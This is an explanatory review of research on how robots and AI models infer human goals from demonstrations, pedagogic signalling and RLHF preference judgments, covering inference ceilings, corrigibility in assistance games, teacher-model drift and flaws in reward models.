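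The gain was more reliable in a simulated navigation task, where the person steered a robot through a grid and the robot then took over from a random square. An expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, while a teacher also visited other good areas. Over 500 random reward functions, robots that watched the teacher had significantly lower regret than those that watched the expert. But every robot interpreted the demonstrations literally, so the experiment supports teaching but didn't test pragmatic reading.

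### When each side plans for the other

To read actions as messages, the robot has to predict how a teacher would act, and that depends on how the robot will read the action. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, solve for both at once:

P(a | r, b) ∝ exp(β · Q(a, b′, r))

b′(r) ∝ P(a | r, b) · b(r)

The robot's belief is b before the person's action a and b′ afterwards. Q is the total reward the two can expect if the person's goal is r and the robot then acts on b′. The first line is the Boltzmann rule for a person who anticipates the robot's reaction, and the second is Bayes' theorem. A solution to both lines is a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium, in which the person correctly predicts how the robot will read each action and the robot correctly models how the person chooses.

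Fisac and colleagues tried this in a simulated kitchen with four possible recipes. With β = 5, the pair in equilibrium cooked the right meal 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for a literal person with a literal robot. When the person was very unreliable (β = 1), the equilibrium pair succeeded 29 per cent of the time and the literal pair 24 per cent, because a message is of little use if the sender often picks the wrong one.

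In a simpler version with two recipes, the robot starts by wrongly believing that the person wants salad. The person, who wants soup, waits at a moment when someone who wanted salad would have added spinach. The pragmatic robot takes the pause as a sign that the person wants soup, while a literal robot that sees the same actions still believes the person wants salad.

Computing such strategies was very slow until Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) introduced a faster method in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Earlier methods searched over plans that specify an action for every goal the person might have. With three actions and six possible recipes, there are 3⁶ = 729 such plans for a single step. The new method searches only over the robot's actions. It can compute the person's choice directly because the person knows the goal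 and the planner has a model of how the robot would respond to each action. With three recipes, this cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four or more, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one still took less than half a second.

### Is it the teaching or the reading that helps?

Comparing a teacher and a pragmatic robot with a literal pair changes both the person and the robot. Malik and colleagues separated the two changes by pairing each kind of simulated person with each kind of robot. The table gives the percentage of meals each pair cooked correctly, with four recipes.

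| Person | Pragmatic robot that expects perfect choices | Pragmatic robot that expects errors | Literal robot that expects perfect choices | Literal robot that expects errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher, no errors | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Teacher, some errors | 96 | 97 | 97 | 75 |
| Literal, no errors | 74 | 69 | 70 | 67 |
| Literal, some errors | 36 | 41 | 38 | 48 |

Most of the benefit came from the person teaching rather than from the robot reading actions as messages. Teachers did better than literal people with every robot, and they did as well with a literal robot that expected perfect choices as with the pragmatic robots. Pragmatic reading was an improvement only over the literal robot that expected errors, and that robot was the best one for error-prone literal people.

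In a pilot study, 12 people did a cooking task on a computer with a pragmatic robot and a literal one. Ten of them preferred the pragmatic robot. It was significantly more successful when there were five possible recipes, but not when there were two, three or four. The researchers had told participants which robot was a "student" that expected to be taught and which was an "observer", so the study does not show how the robots compare when people aren't told this. Many participants still said they had behaved much the same with both. One said she chose ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible with both robots.

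Reading actions as messages may help more when the learner sees few demonstrations. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) describe a teacher who wants a blue block next to a green one that already has a red block beside it. Moving the blue block over would leave it next to both, so a good teacher moves the green block to the blue one instead. The researchers trained simulated teachers and learners to act in ways that let each recognise its own goals from its own movements. These pairs learned faster than ordinary ones, especially from few demonstrations. This fits the lawn example, where more walks made a pragmatic learner's misreadings of literal people worse.

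### A belief that the person cannot change

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that a literal robot can fail even when the person never makes a mistake. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the third block and the robot places the last. Each of these two blocks earns 1 point if correct and loses 1 if wrong, so the right shape earns 2 points and the wrong shape earns 0.

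Let b be the robot's prior belief that the person wants the wide shape. A literal person who wants it always places the third block at the side. One who wants the tall shape can place it in either position, and so picks the side half the time. After a side placement, the literal robot's belief in the wide shape is

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this the inference ceiling. The calculation already assumes that the person chooses perfectly, so treating the person as more reliable cannot raise the ceiling.

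The robot completes the wide shape only if its belief that the person wants that shape is above one half, which requires b to be above 1/3. At b = 0.2, a side placement raises this belief to only 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person places the third block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that they want the tall shape and completes it by placing its own block at the side. So when b is below 1/3, a person who wants the wide shape gets the tall one wherever they place the third block.

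Such a ceiling exists whenever every action that suits one goal equally well suits another. Suppose the person's goal has k equally good actions, and a rival goal has those k and possibly others, m in all. After any of the k actions, the belief in the person's goal can rise no higher than

m · b / (m · b + k · (1 − b))

If both goals have exactly the same good actions, m equals k and the belief never changes. A rival goal that allows more actions raises the ceiling, because a person with that goal would have been less likely to happen to choose one of the k actions.

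### One round of reasoning about teaching

The pragmatic robot removes the ceiling by working out what a teacher would do when facing a literal robot that usually, but not always, picks the better placement. As an example, we can use b = 0.2 and a β of 1 for the imagined literal robot.

1. After a side placement, the imagined robot's belief in the wide shape is 0.33. It places its own block at the side with probability 0.34 and on top with probability 0.66.
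2. After a top placement, it is certain that the person wants the tall shape. It places its own block at the side with probability 0.88.
3. A teacher who wants the wide shape can expect 0.68 points from a side placement and −0.24 from a top placement, so they choose the side.
4. A teacher who wants the tall shape can expect 1.32 points from a side placement and 1.76 from a top placement, so they choose the top.

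The two goals now lead to different actions, although a literal person with the tall goal would have been indifferent. If the pragmatic robot assumes that teachers always choose the better action, it becomes certain of the wide shape after a side placement and of the tall shape after a top placement. This holds for any b between 0 and 1.

The assumption that the teacher chooses almost perfectly matters a lot. At b = 0.2, a teacher with the tall goal prefers the top by 0.44 points, and we calculate that the robot must assume a β of at least 2.7 before a side placement convinces it that the wide shape is more likely. At b = 0.01, this preference shrinks to 0.017 points and the required β rises to about 270. A literal robot that is already almost sure of the tall shape will probably build it either way, so a teacher who wants that shape has hardly any reason to choose carefully. Ghosal and colleagues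 found that overestimating β was usually more harmful than underestimating it, and a robot that followed their advice would often leave the ceiling in place.

Once people know that the robot is pragmatic, however, they have a much stronger reason to choose carefully. Someone who wants the tall shape now loses 2 points by placing a block at the side. So the code is hard to work out from first principles but worth following once both sides know it.

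### When a single round is enough

Teacher and robot could go on reasoning about each other for ever, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round is enough if the game meets two conditions:

- **Distinct signals.** For every possible goal, the actions that a teacher would prefer are different from those for any other goal.
- **No cost.** After any of these signals, the pair can still earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

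In such a game, a perfectly rational teacher's first action reveals the goal, and the robot then acts as if it had known the goal from the start. This result is optimal because no pair of strategies can do better than one with a fully informed robot. Because the reward is shared, neither the teacher nor the robot could gain by changing its strategy alone.

Many tasks don't meet these conditions. A person can give each goal its own signal only if there are at least as many actions as goals. In the paperclip example, the person has three actions for infinitely many values of θ, and signalling a near-even preference means giving up a little reward.

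Their algorithm, Pragmatic–Pedagogic Best Response, checks both conditions as it goes:

1. Work out what a literal person would do under each goal.
2. For each of the person's actions, calculate a literal robot's belief and its slightly unreliable response.
3. For each goal, find the actions that would earn the most given those responses.
4. Stop if the same action turns up for two goals, or if a signal would cost reward.
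5. Otherwise, return a list that matches each signal to its goal.

The number of steps grows in proportion to the product of the number of goals, the number of actions the person can take and the number the robot can take, so a robot could run the procedure while working. The procedure gives no strategy for a game that fails the test, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave for later work the cases where an action narrows down the goals without identifying a single one.

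They checked the method by calculating both robots' beliefs in the block example for a range of priors and values of β. As β grew, the literal robot's belief levelled off at the ceiling, while the pragmatic robot's approached certainty. This confirms the mathematics in one small task, but they tested no human participants.

### Who benefits from the extra control?

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also argue that a pragmatic robot gives people more control over the outcome, even if its model of them is inaccurate. They call a robot corrigible if the person can steer it to any goal, whatever the robot believed at first. The pragmatic robot in the block example is corrigible because a person can always get the wide shape by placing a block at the side and the tall shape by placing one on top, whether or not they know they have these options.

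However, a literal person with the tall goal still places the block at the side half the time. The pragmatic robot reads this as a request for the wide shape and builds the wrong one. When b is below 1/3, the literal robot always builds the tall shape, so it is wrong only when the person wanted the wide one.

Suppose a fraction p of people are teachers and b is also the true share of people who want the wide shape. The literal robot then fails with probability b, and the pragmatic robot with probability (1 − p)(1 − b)/2. Both mistakes cost 2 points, so by the same break-even reasoning as on the lawn, the pragmatic robot does better only if

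p > 1 − 2b / (1 − b)

| Share who want the wide shape (b) | Literal robot's failures | Pragmatic robot's failures if nobody teaches | Share of teachers needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 30% | 35% | 14% |
| 0.20 | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| 0.10 | 10% | 45% | 78% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 49.5% | 98% |

When b is above 1/3, the two robots act identically. Below 1/3, the less common the wide shape is, the more teachers it takes to justify pragmatic reading. At b = 0.01, a person with the rare goal has no influence over the literal robot. The pragmatic robot gives them influence but fails almost half of the literal people who want the usual shape. More control therefore doesn't guarantee better results when people don't know what their actions mean to the robot.

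The comparison changes if the robot's prior is wrong. Suppose the robot starts with b = 0.01, but 20 per cent of people want the wide shape. The literal robot then fails 20 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent, and the share of people who must teach for the pragmatic robot to do as well falls from 98 to 50 per cent. If more than a third of people want the wide shape, the pragmatic robot does better even if nobody teaches. It relies on the person's action instead of the prior, so it suits designers who know more about how people will signal than about what they will want.

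The example also leaves out other ways a person might stay in control, such as removing the last block, correcting the robot or switching it off. Any of these would limit the harm from both the literal robot's inflexibility and a pragmatic robot's misreading.

### Learning the code

A person who uses the same robot repeatedly can learn how it interprets their actions. Suppose someone who wants the tall shape places a block at the side, sees the wide shape appear, and always starts with the top from then on. The pragmatic robot fails this person at most once. A literal robot whose prior stays the same fails on every task where the person wants the wide shape. If that is one task in five, the pragmatic robot is ahead on average after five tasks, and if it is one in a hundred, after a hundred. A household robot might be used long enough to make up for an early misunderstanding, but a machine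 that strangers use once would not.

Some codes are easier to learn than others. Fisac and colleagues describe a person who can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. The reverse code, in which blue means red, is just as consistent if both sides use it, but people tend to settle on the obvious one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac make their code more natural by deriving it from what a literal person would do. A side placement was already weak evidence for the wide shape, and the code makes it conclusive. No one has tested whether people would find that code by themselves.

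The robot could also do some of the learning. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which the person may have a new goal in each round and the assistant sees only the person's action and the reward that follows. In the paper's method, the person changes strategy rarely and the assistant adapts quickly, so the assistant has time to adjust to each strategy. The method guarantees that, over time, the pair earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean that randomised algorithms could efficiently solve a large class of problems that appear hard.

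Agreeing on part of a code in advance speeds this up. By the proven rates, halving the average shortfall from that 63 per cent takes about 16 times as many rounds if the person and the assistant start with nothing agreed, but only about four times as many if they share a table that translates sequences of the person's actions into strategies for the assistant. But the guarantee requires the person to follow an algorithm too. It also requires the assistant to learn the true reward after every round, which a household robot usually could not do.

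In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) use recordings to learn how people behave, instead of choosing between a literal and a pedagogic formula. Their assistant helps a person build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰. They recorded five people building houses, half the time alone and half the time with an expert helper, and modelled human behaviour by combining imitation of these recordings with planning. Assistants trained with this kind of model worked best across a range of simulated people. Those trained to expect people to maximise reward, with or without random errors, did worst.

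In a study with 16 participants, the best assistant significantly reduced the number of building actions participants had to take. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.0 for an expert human and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert human. The best assistant also read some actions as messages. When a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the other misplaced ones, although nobody had given it a rule that correcting one block applies to others.

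## Can a learner find out whether a person is teaching, and does knowing help?

A learner could try to infer from a person's behaviour whether they are teaching, instead of assuming the answer in advance. In simulations this helps, provided the person teaches in one of the ways the learner considers. Real people are harder to classify, and a more accurate description of how they teach does not always help a learner infer what they want.

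### An attempt to repair the pragmatic learner

Milli and Dragan's literal learner did at least as well as their pragmatic one with people who were trying to teach, so they looked for a way to improve the pragmatic learner. They suspected that these people were teaching only some of the time. Their earlier fits were consistent with this. The literal model fit three in ten of these people better than the teaching model did, and the best description of the whole group was a mixture in which each action was equally likely to come from either model.

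They then simulated teachers who mixed the two styles, and measured how often the pragmatic learner picked the right reward function.

| Simulated teachers | Pragmatic learner's accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| All follow the teaching model | About 100% |
| 70% follow the teaching model, 30% the literal model | 90% |
| Everyone mixes, with a probability of 0.5 | 97% |
| Everyone mixes, each with the probability that best fits one real person | 90% |

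Giving each person their own probability of teaching lowered the pragmatic learner's accuracy more than giving everyone the same one, presumably because some people then hardly teach at all. The literal learner's accuracy barely changed in any of these cases, but it was still below 90 per cent, so mixing explains only part of the pragmatic learner's poor results with real teachers.

Milli and Dragan tried the obvious repair, which is to use the mixture as the pragmatic learner's model of the person, but the learner's inferences from real teachers did not become more accurate. They describe the repair as estimating how pedagogic each person is, but they only show results for one mixing probability shared by everyone. The results therefore leave open whether fitting the probability to each person would help.

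### Why a better prediction can be a worse inference

A model of a person predicts behaviour from a goal, whereas the learner has to infer the goal from behaviour. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that the model that is better at the first task can be worse at the second. There are two possible goals, A and B, and three possible demonstrations. The data contain nine demonstrations from people whose goals are known:

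| True goal | Demonstration 1 | Demonstration 2 | Demonstration 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The first model gives these probabilities of each demonstration:

| Goal | Demonstration 1 | Demonstration 2 | Demonstration 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The second model swaps the last two probabilities for goal B:

| Goal | Demonstration 1 | Demonstration 2 | Demonstration 3 |
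| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The predictive likelihood is the probability of all nine demonstrations, given the goals. It is (2/3)⁶(1/3)³ for the first model and (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵ for the second, so it is four times as high for the first.

The inferential likelihood is the probability the learner gives to all nine true goals after seeing the demonstrations and applying Bayes' theorem, starting from even odds. Demonstrations 1 and 3 reveal the goal under both models, so only the three cases of demonstration 2 matter. The first model gives each goal a probability of 1/2 in those cases, for a total of (1/2)³ = 1/8, or 0.125. The second gives 1/3 to goal A and 2/3 to goal B. Since one of the three people had goal A and two had goal B, its total is (1/3)(2/3)² = 4/27, or 0.148. The worse predictor is therefore better at inferring goals. (The paper prints the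 last exponent as 3, which would give 0.099 and reverse the result, but the data contain only two such people.)

The first model does worse even though its probabilities match the data exactly. This is because the learner assumes that the two goals are equally common, when six of the nine people had goal B. If the learner started with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, the first model would score 0.148 and the second 0.128. The second model did better only because its error happened to offset the wrong prior.

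If the prior and the model of the person are both completely correct, no other model can infer goals better on average. But models of people are never completely correct, and a model can predict well by getting irrelevant details right. Suppose people stroll rather than hurry on 90 per cent of walks, whatever the rule about the grass, and choose the route that points to the true rule on 80 per cent. One model has the correct probabilities for pace but gives each route a probability of one half. Another has the correct probabilities for the routes but gives each pace a probability of one half. The first gives the observed walks a higher probability, 0.36 per walk against 0.30 (as a geometric average), but a learner using it can't learn anything about the rule.

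Something similar may have happened in the colour experiment. The teaching model was better than the literal model at predicting what the would-be teachers did, but slightly worse at guessing their goals. Its predictions may have been better largely because it allowed for detours and loops, but it may have drawn the wrong conclusions about particular colours from those loops.

### Training a learner to infer goals directly

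A designer could instead choose the model with the highest inferential likelihood. Milli and Dragan mention this option but warn that it is harder to compute because the denominator in Bayes' theorem involves every candidate reward function.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, avoid the problem by not modelling the person. They collect behaviour from many tasks with known reward functions and train a neural network to predict the reward from the behaviour. The network condenses one or more trajectories into a summary of the task, then uses the summary to estimate the reward of any state.

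With enough data and a flexible enough network, the estimates provably approach the average reward function that a learner with a perfect model of the person would calculate. The person's behaviour can take any form, including gestures, but it must come from the same distribution in training and in use.

In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the demonstrations showed only an arm reaching towards the goal. On a scale where 0 means no progress and 1 means reaching the goal, robots trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for robots trained on the true rewards. Three methods that imitate demonstrations scored 0 or less. In a set of gridworlds, the network matched or beat a method that first learned to predict the demonstrator's behaviour and then worked backwards to the reward. This result supports training directly for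 inference.

The method needs a lot of labelled data. The gesture result used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states with known rewards. In a test with more misleading demonstrations, cutting the tasks to 80 lowered the score from 0.78 to 0.50. When the labelled states didn't cover everywhere the robot might go, the network sometimes learned rewards that the robot could exploit.

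These tests used only simulated demonstrators. To use the method with a mixture of teachers and literal people, a designer would need recordings of both, in about the proportions the robot will meet, on tasks where the designer already knows what each person wants. The network would then not need to classify explicitly who was teaching.

### Keeping several hypotheses about the person

Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, keep a model of the person but allow for several teaching strategies. The learner updates its belief in each combination of a reward function r and a strategy s:

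b′(r, s) ∝ P(a | r, s) · b(r, s)

Here a is the person's action, and b and b′ are the beliefs before and after it.

In the lawn example, this corrects the pragmatic learner's worst mistake, concluding from four crossings in ten walks that the grass was almost certainly forbidden. With the same assumptions about slips, a learner that starts with even odds on whether the person is teaching ends up assigning a probability of 0.9997 to the grass being allowed. It also becomes almost certain that the person isn't teaching, because a teacher would have crossed either much more often or hardly at all.

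If the grass is forbidden, both kinds of person keep to the pavement, so the learner can't tell them apart. It doesn't need to here, because both interpretations lead to the same conclusion.

Losey and O'Malley simulated a robot sorting screws into short and long. In each round, a person pointed to one short screw, and the robot then sorted ten. Some people deliberately pointed to a screw close to the boundary between short and long, while others chose any short screw at random. Over repeated rounds, a robot that tracked both possibilities made fewer mistakes than a robot that assumed only one strategy, whichever one it was. This remained true when 90 per cent of people chose deliberately and the robot initially treated the strategies as equally common.

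Losey and O'Malley also simulated people who demonstrated a task in a gridworld while favouring squares with high or low immediate rewards to different degrees. The learner that inferred this bias lost less reward than learners that assumed either extreme. Their experiment did not compare this learner with one that assumed no bias. That assumption is the standard one and falls in the middle of the range they simulated, so the experiment does not show that inferring the bias is better than the standard approach.

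The learner's list of strategies must also include the one the person is using. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that, in general, a learner can't work out both what a person wants and how they act on it from behaviour alone. Considering only a few strategies avoids this problem, but a person may follow none of them. The walker who keeps to the pavement out of habit would mislead this learner too. Losey and O'Malley found that their gridworld learner coped well when people took some completely random actions, but a habit is a consistent error and may be more misleading.

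### Does knowing the strategy help with real people?

Some of the best evidence comes from people who train a learner with praise and punishment. Loftin and colleagues had people teach a virtual dog to chase rats. 125 participants usually praised correct moves and gave no response to wrong ones, while 93 usually responded to both. With the first group, silence suggests the move was wrong. A learner can find out what a trainer's silence means by checking how that trainer responded to moves the learner already knows were right or wrong.

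In a study with 43 users, a learner that inferred the trainer's strategy reached fully correct behaviour in 50 per cent of sessions, compared with 23 per cent for a learner that expected a response to nearly every move. The two did not differ detectably in how quickly they got half or three quarters of the moves right, probably because the first learner needed some feedback before it could infer the strategy. All the users were teaching, though, so the study does not show whether a learner can distinguish a teacher from someone just doing a task.

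Recognising a person's strategy helps only if the learner acts on it. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested three language models from 2025 on instructions for building with blocks. Two speakers sometimes left out a colour or a number. The missing detail always matched the previous structure for the first speaker, but it didn't match for 8 of the second speaker's 12 incomplete instructions. All three models were less confident with the second speaker, though the difference was very small for Claude Opus 4.5.

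In another version, a correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and the models could give up 5 points to ask about a missing detail. Making the usual assumption would earn 10 points per incomplete instruction with the first speaker, but lose 3.3 on average with the second. Asking would earn a net 5 points with either. A good builder would therefore learn to ask only the second speaker.

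| Model | Questions to the reliable speaker | Questions to the unreliable speaker | Correct structures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

GPT-5.1 had adjusted its confidence the most, yet it asked almost no questions. The other two asked both speakers nearly equally often.

### When the teacher has the wrong picture of the learner

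A teacher can also misjudge the learner. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 papers on people teaching robots. In some of the studies, scripted movements and gaze made robots look as if they were learning when they were not. People exaggerated their actions and changed their demonstrations to help, but this had no effect on what the robots did later. The review is preliminary and covers papers from a single reference list, so it can't show how common such misunderstandings are.

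Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, study a teacher whose beliefs about the learner have become outdated. They use the term "teacher-model drift" for the gap between what the learner believes and what the teacher thinks it believes. For example, after one family member teaches a robot where the mug goes, another may waste time teaching it again.

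In their set-up, a teacher shows the learner two arrangements and says which is better. If the learner chooses the pair, it doesn't know what the answer will be, so it gains at most one bit of information on average, enough to halve the possibilities. A teacher who knows the answer can choose a pair that rules out more than half.

This advantage depends on knowing which possibilities the learner is still considering. In a simplified case where every lesson completely rules out some equally likely possibilities, the drift in bits is

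D = log₂(possibilities the teacher thinks remain / possibilities that really remain)

Suppose a learner has two teachers and starts with 16 possibilities, which the second teacher reduces to 4. The first teacher missed those lessons and still thinks there are 16, so the drift is log₂(16/4) = 2 bits. The first teacher then chooses a pair that rules out 12 of the 16, expecting to provide 2 bits. If the learner has already excluded the same 12, it gains no information from the pair.

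The learner can prevent this with an understanding statement, a message that shows the teacher what it has learned. In the simplified case, a true statement reduces the drift by exactly as many bits as it removes from the teacher's outdated picture. Mirenzi and Admoni compare summary statements, which report the learner's average belief, with targeted statements. To choose a targeted statement, the learner also considers what the teacher probably thinks the learner believes, and picks the fact that would correct the most errors. This requires second-order theory of mind, the ability to reason about what someone else thinks you think.

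The researchers simulated four teachers who took turns of two rounds each and could not see one another's lessons. The task had between 10 and 30 features, and they counted the rounds until the learner's beliefs closely matched the true reward.

| Who chooses the comparisons | Rounds needed per feature |
| --- | --- |
| The learner | About 1.6 |
| Teachers who always know what the learner believes | About 0.8 |
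| Four alternating teachers, no statements | About 1.1 |
| Four alternating teachers, targeted statements | About 0.95 |

Fully informed teachers needed half as many rounds as the learner did when it chose its own comparisons. Drift removed part of this advantage, and targeted statements recovered about half of what was lost. Summary statements helped with 10 features but not with 20 or more. Even without statements, the alternating teachers were faster than the learner choosing for itself, although they were also simulated and never made mistakes.

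### Correcting real teachers

Mirenzi and Admoni then had 101 people teach a virtual robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. Each person took turns with a simulated teacher whose lessons they couldn't see.

The robot's final beliefs were closer to the true reward with targeted statements than with summary statements or no statements. The effects were small. The average improvement over no statements was 0.30 of the standard deviation of the differences between conditions. If those differences followed a bell curve, about 62 per cent of people would get a better result with targeted statements than with none.

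The final beliefs also reflect the simulated teacher's lessons, so the researchers separately measured how much regret each person removed in their own rounds. Targeted statements again did better than none, but their advantage over summary statements was tiny and not statistically significant. The study therefore gives only mixed support for modelling what the teacher thinks rather than just reporting what the robot believes. It also included conditions where the robot chose the comparisons, but the paper doesn't analyse them. It is unclear whether real people keep the simulated teachers' advantage.

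A single teacher can also misjudge what the learner has understood, even without missing any lessons. In *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026), people taught a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards. Someone teaching that red cards go in one bin and blue cards in another may keep showing typical examples and overlook the cards that would show the rule isn't about shape. The learner compares the teacher's choices with several models of the teacher, some of which include such biases. If it detects a likely misunderstanding, it tells the teacher what they seem to want it to know and which alternative is still possible. In a simulation with a biased teacher, the learner gave the correct model of the teacher a probability of 0.99.

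The researchers analysed data from 30 people who taught this learner and two others that could only report their own uncertainty. After this learner's two-part statements, people chose more informative cards than after two statements from either of the others, and they rated its feedback as more useful. But the sessions were not detectably shorter, and people were no more confident that the learner understood. Many said the learners seemed the same or were equally easy to teach.

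## Do the same errors arise when language models learn from human judgments?

Developers usually adjust a language model in two stages. In the first, the model learns to imitate example answers that people have written. In the second, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), other people, called raters, compare the model's answers. A separate reward model learns to score answers so that the Boltzmann rule explains the raters' choices, and the developers train the language model to write answers that score highly.

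Written examples resemble demonstrations, so errors about people's options and intentions could also arise when language models learn from them. There is much less direct evidence of this than for gridworlds and robot arms. Researchers have shown that changing which answers are shown can reverse what a reward model learns. Most of what they know about how raters judge, and how people behave when they are training an AI, comes from simple games.

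### Written examples

A written example shows what its author could produce with the knowledge and time available. Suppose a writer has ten minutes to answer a medical question. They have time for one line or a paragraph, but not for a thorough answer with references. They write the paragraph. A learner that considered only the two available options would infer that the writer values thoroughness. If it wrongly included the thorough answer as a third option, it would learn little or nothing about what the writer values, like the robot watching the commuter who hadn't heard of the new railway station.

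Ordinary training on examples doesn't make this mistake, because it doesn't infer a reward. It makes the model more likely to write such paragraphs, so the model picks up the writer's limits along with their skills. The mistake could return if a developer trained a reward model to score the paragraph higher than longer answers written by a language model. The reward model would treat ten minutes' work as preferable to answers the writer had no time to write. This is an argument by analogy, and none of the studies discussed below measured the effect.

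### An alternative that isn't on the screen

When a rater compares two answers, the learner knows which two the rater saw, but the rater can also judge each answer against something else they have in mind. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using clips of a vehicle crossing a grid. Each move subtracts 1 point, each coin adds 1, and reaching the goal adds 50.

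Most learners assume that raters prefer the clip with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within it. Raters may instead go by regret, measured here against the best decisions the vehicle could have made:

regret(clip) = Σ [V(s) − Q(s, a)]

V(s) is the most the vehicle can still earn from state s, and Q(s, a) is the most it can still earn after taking action a there. The sum runs over the steps in the clip.

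Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from the goal (the example is ours). In one clip, it makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins. In the other, it makes three moves towards the goal and collects none.

| Clip | Partial return | Most it can earn by the end | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Away from the goal, two coins | −1 | 40 | 4 |
| Towards the goal, no coins | −3 | 44 | 0 |

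A rater who goes by regret will almost certainly choose the second clip. If the learner assumes that the rater goes by partial return, it infers that coins are bad, because both clips have the same number of moves and only the first has coins. It makes this mistake because its calculation leaves out the rater's comparison of each clip with the best route to the goal.

According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, Knox and others found in a 2022 study that regret described people's choices better than partial return did, and that learning with regret produced more accurate reward functions.

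The problem mostly disappears when raters compare two answers to the same question. If the best possible answer is worth V, answer A has a regret of V − r(A) and answer B has a regret of V − r(B). The difference is r(B) − r(A), so V cancels out. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore note that the two models hardly differ for most language-model training, which deals with single responses, but they expect the distinction to matter for training on longer sequences of decisions. It could also matter when raters score one answer at a time, because V would not cancel out.

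### Changing the raters instead of the model

The same researchers tried to make people fit the learner's assumptions. They taught participants the reward function but hid it from the learner, so the researchers could check each choice against it. They then steered some groups towards partial return and others towards regret, and compared both with a control group.

| What the researchers did | People per group | Did choices move towards partial return? | Towards regret? |
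| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Displayed each clip's partial return or regret | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in one game and tested people in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed only the wording of the question | 9 | Slightly | Not detectably |

In the third experiment, calculating regret and then learning a new game may have tired people out. The control group's choices also already fit regret fairly well, which left less room for improvement.

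In the last experiment, the researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about either immediate outcomes or good decision-making. This is the easiest change for a developer to copy, but it doesn't always work as intended. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to draw attention to the vehicle's end position shifted people's choices significantly towards regret instead.

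Steering people usually improved the learned reward functions too, except when people were taught to use partial return and were tested in the same game. Those people's choices fit the learner's model better than the control group's did, but the reward functions learned from them led to good behaviour less often.

### When more answers teach the wrong lesson

Some developers let raters choose from more than two answers. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) showed in *RLHF and IIA* that this can reverse what a reward model learns, even when the model is given every option the rater had. The error comes from the Boltzmann rule's assumption that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available.

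To adapt one of their examples, suppose 60 per cent of raters like informative answers and 40 per cent like concise ones. They choose from two equally good informative answers and one concise answer. Each informative answer gets 30 per cent of the choices and the concise one gets 40 per cent, so the reward model scores the concise answer higher by ln(0.4 / 0.3), or 0.29. If raters had seen only one answer of each kind, the model would have scored the informative one higher.

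Xu and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. They also used GPT-4 to simulate raters, instructing it to look for a concise answer 30 per cent of the time and an informative one 70 per cent. The raters chose a GPT-4 answer about 70 per cent of the time, whether they saw two answers or four.

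The researchers trained one reward model on 800 choices between a GPT-3.5 answer and a GPT-4 answer, and another on 800 choices among one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. On new pairs, the first model picked the preferred answer about 70 per cent of the time, and the second less than half the time. In the second model's training data, votes for GPT-4 were split among three answers, so each got about 23 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for the GPT-3.5 answer.

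This shows that the error can occur in a real reward model, but the raters were simulated and the selection was deliberately lopsided. Xu and colleagues say other questions gave similar results, though they report only this one.

They suggest that converting each choice into pairwise comparisons might help. If the chosen answer counts as beating each of the others, we calculate that the concise answer in the three-answer example would still beat each informative one by 4 to 3. A full ranking would work better, because 60 per cent of raters would put both informative answers above the concise one.

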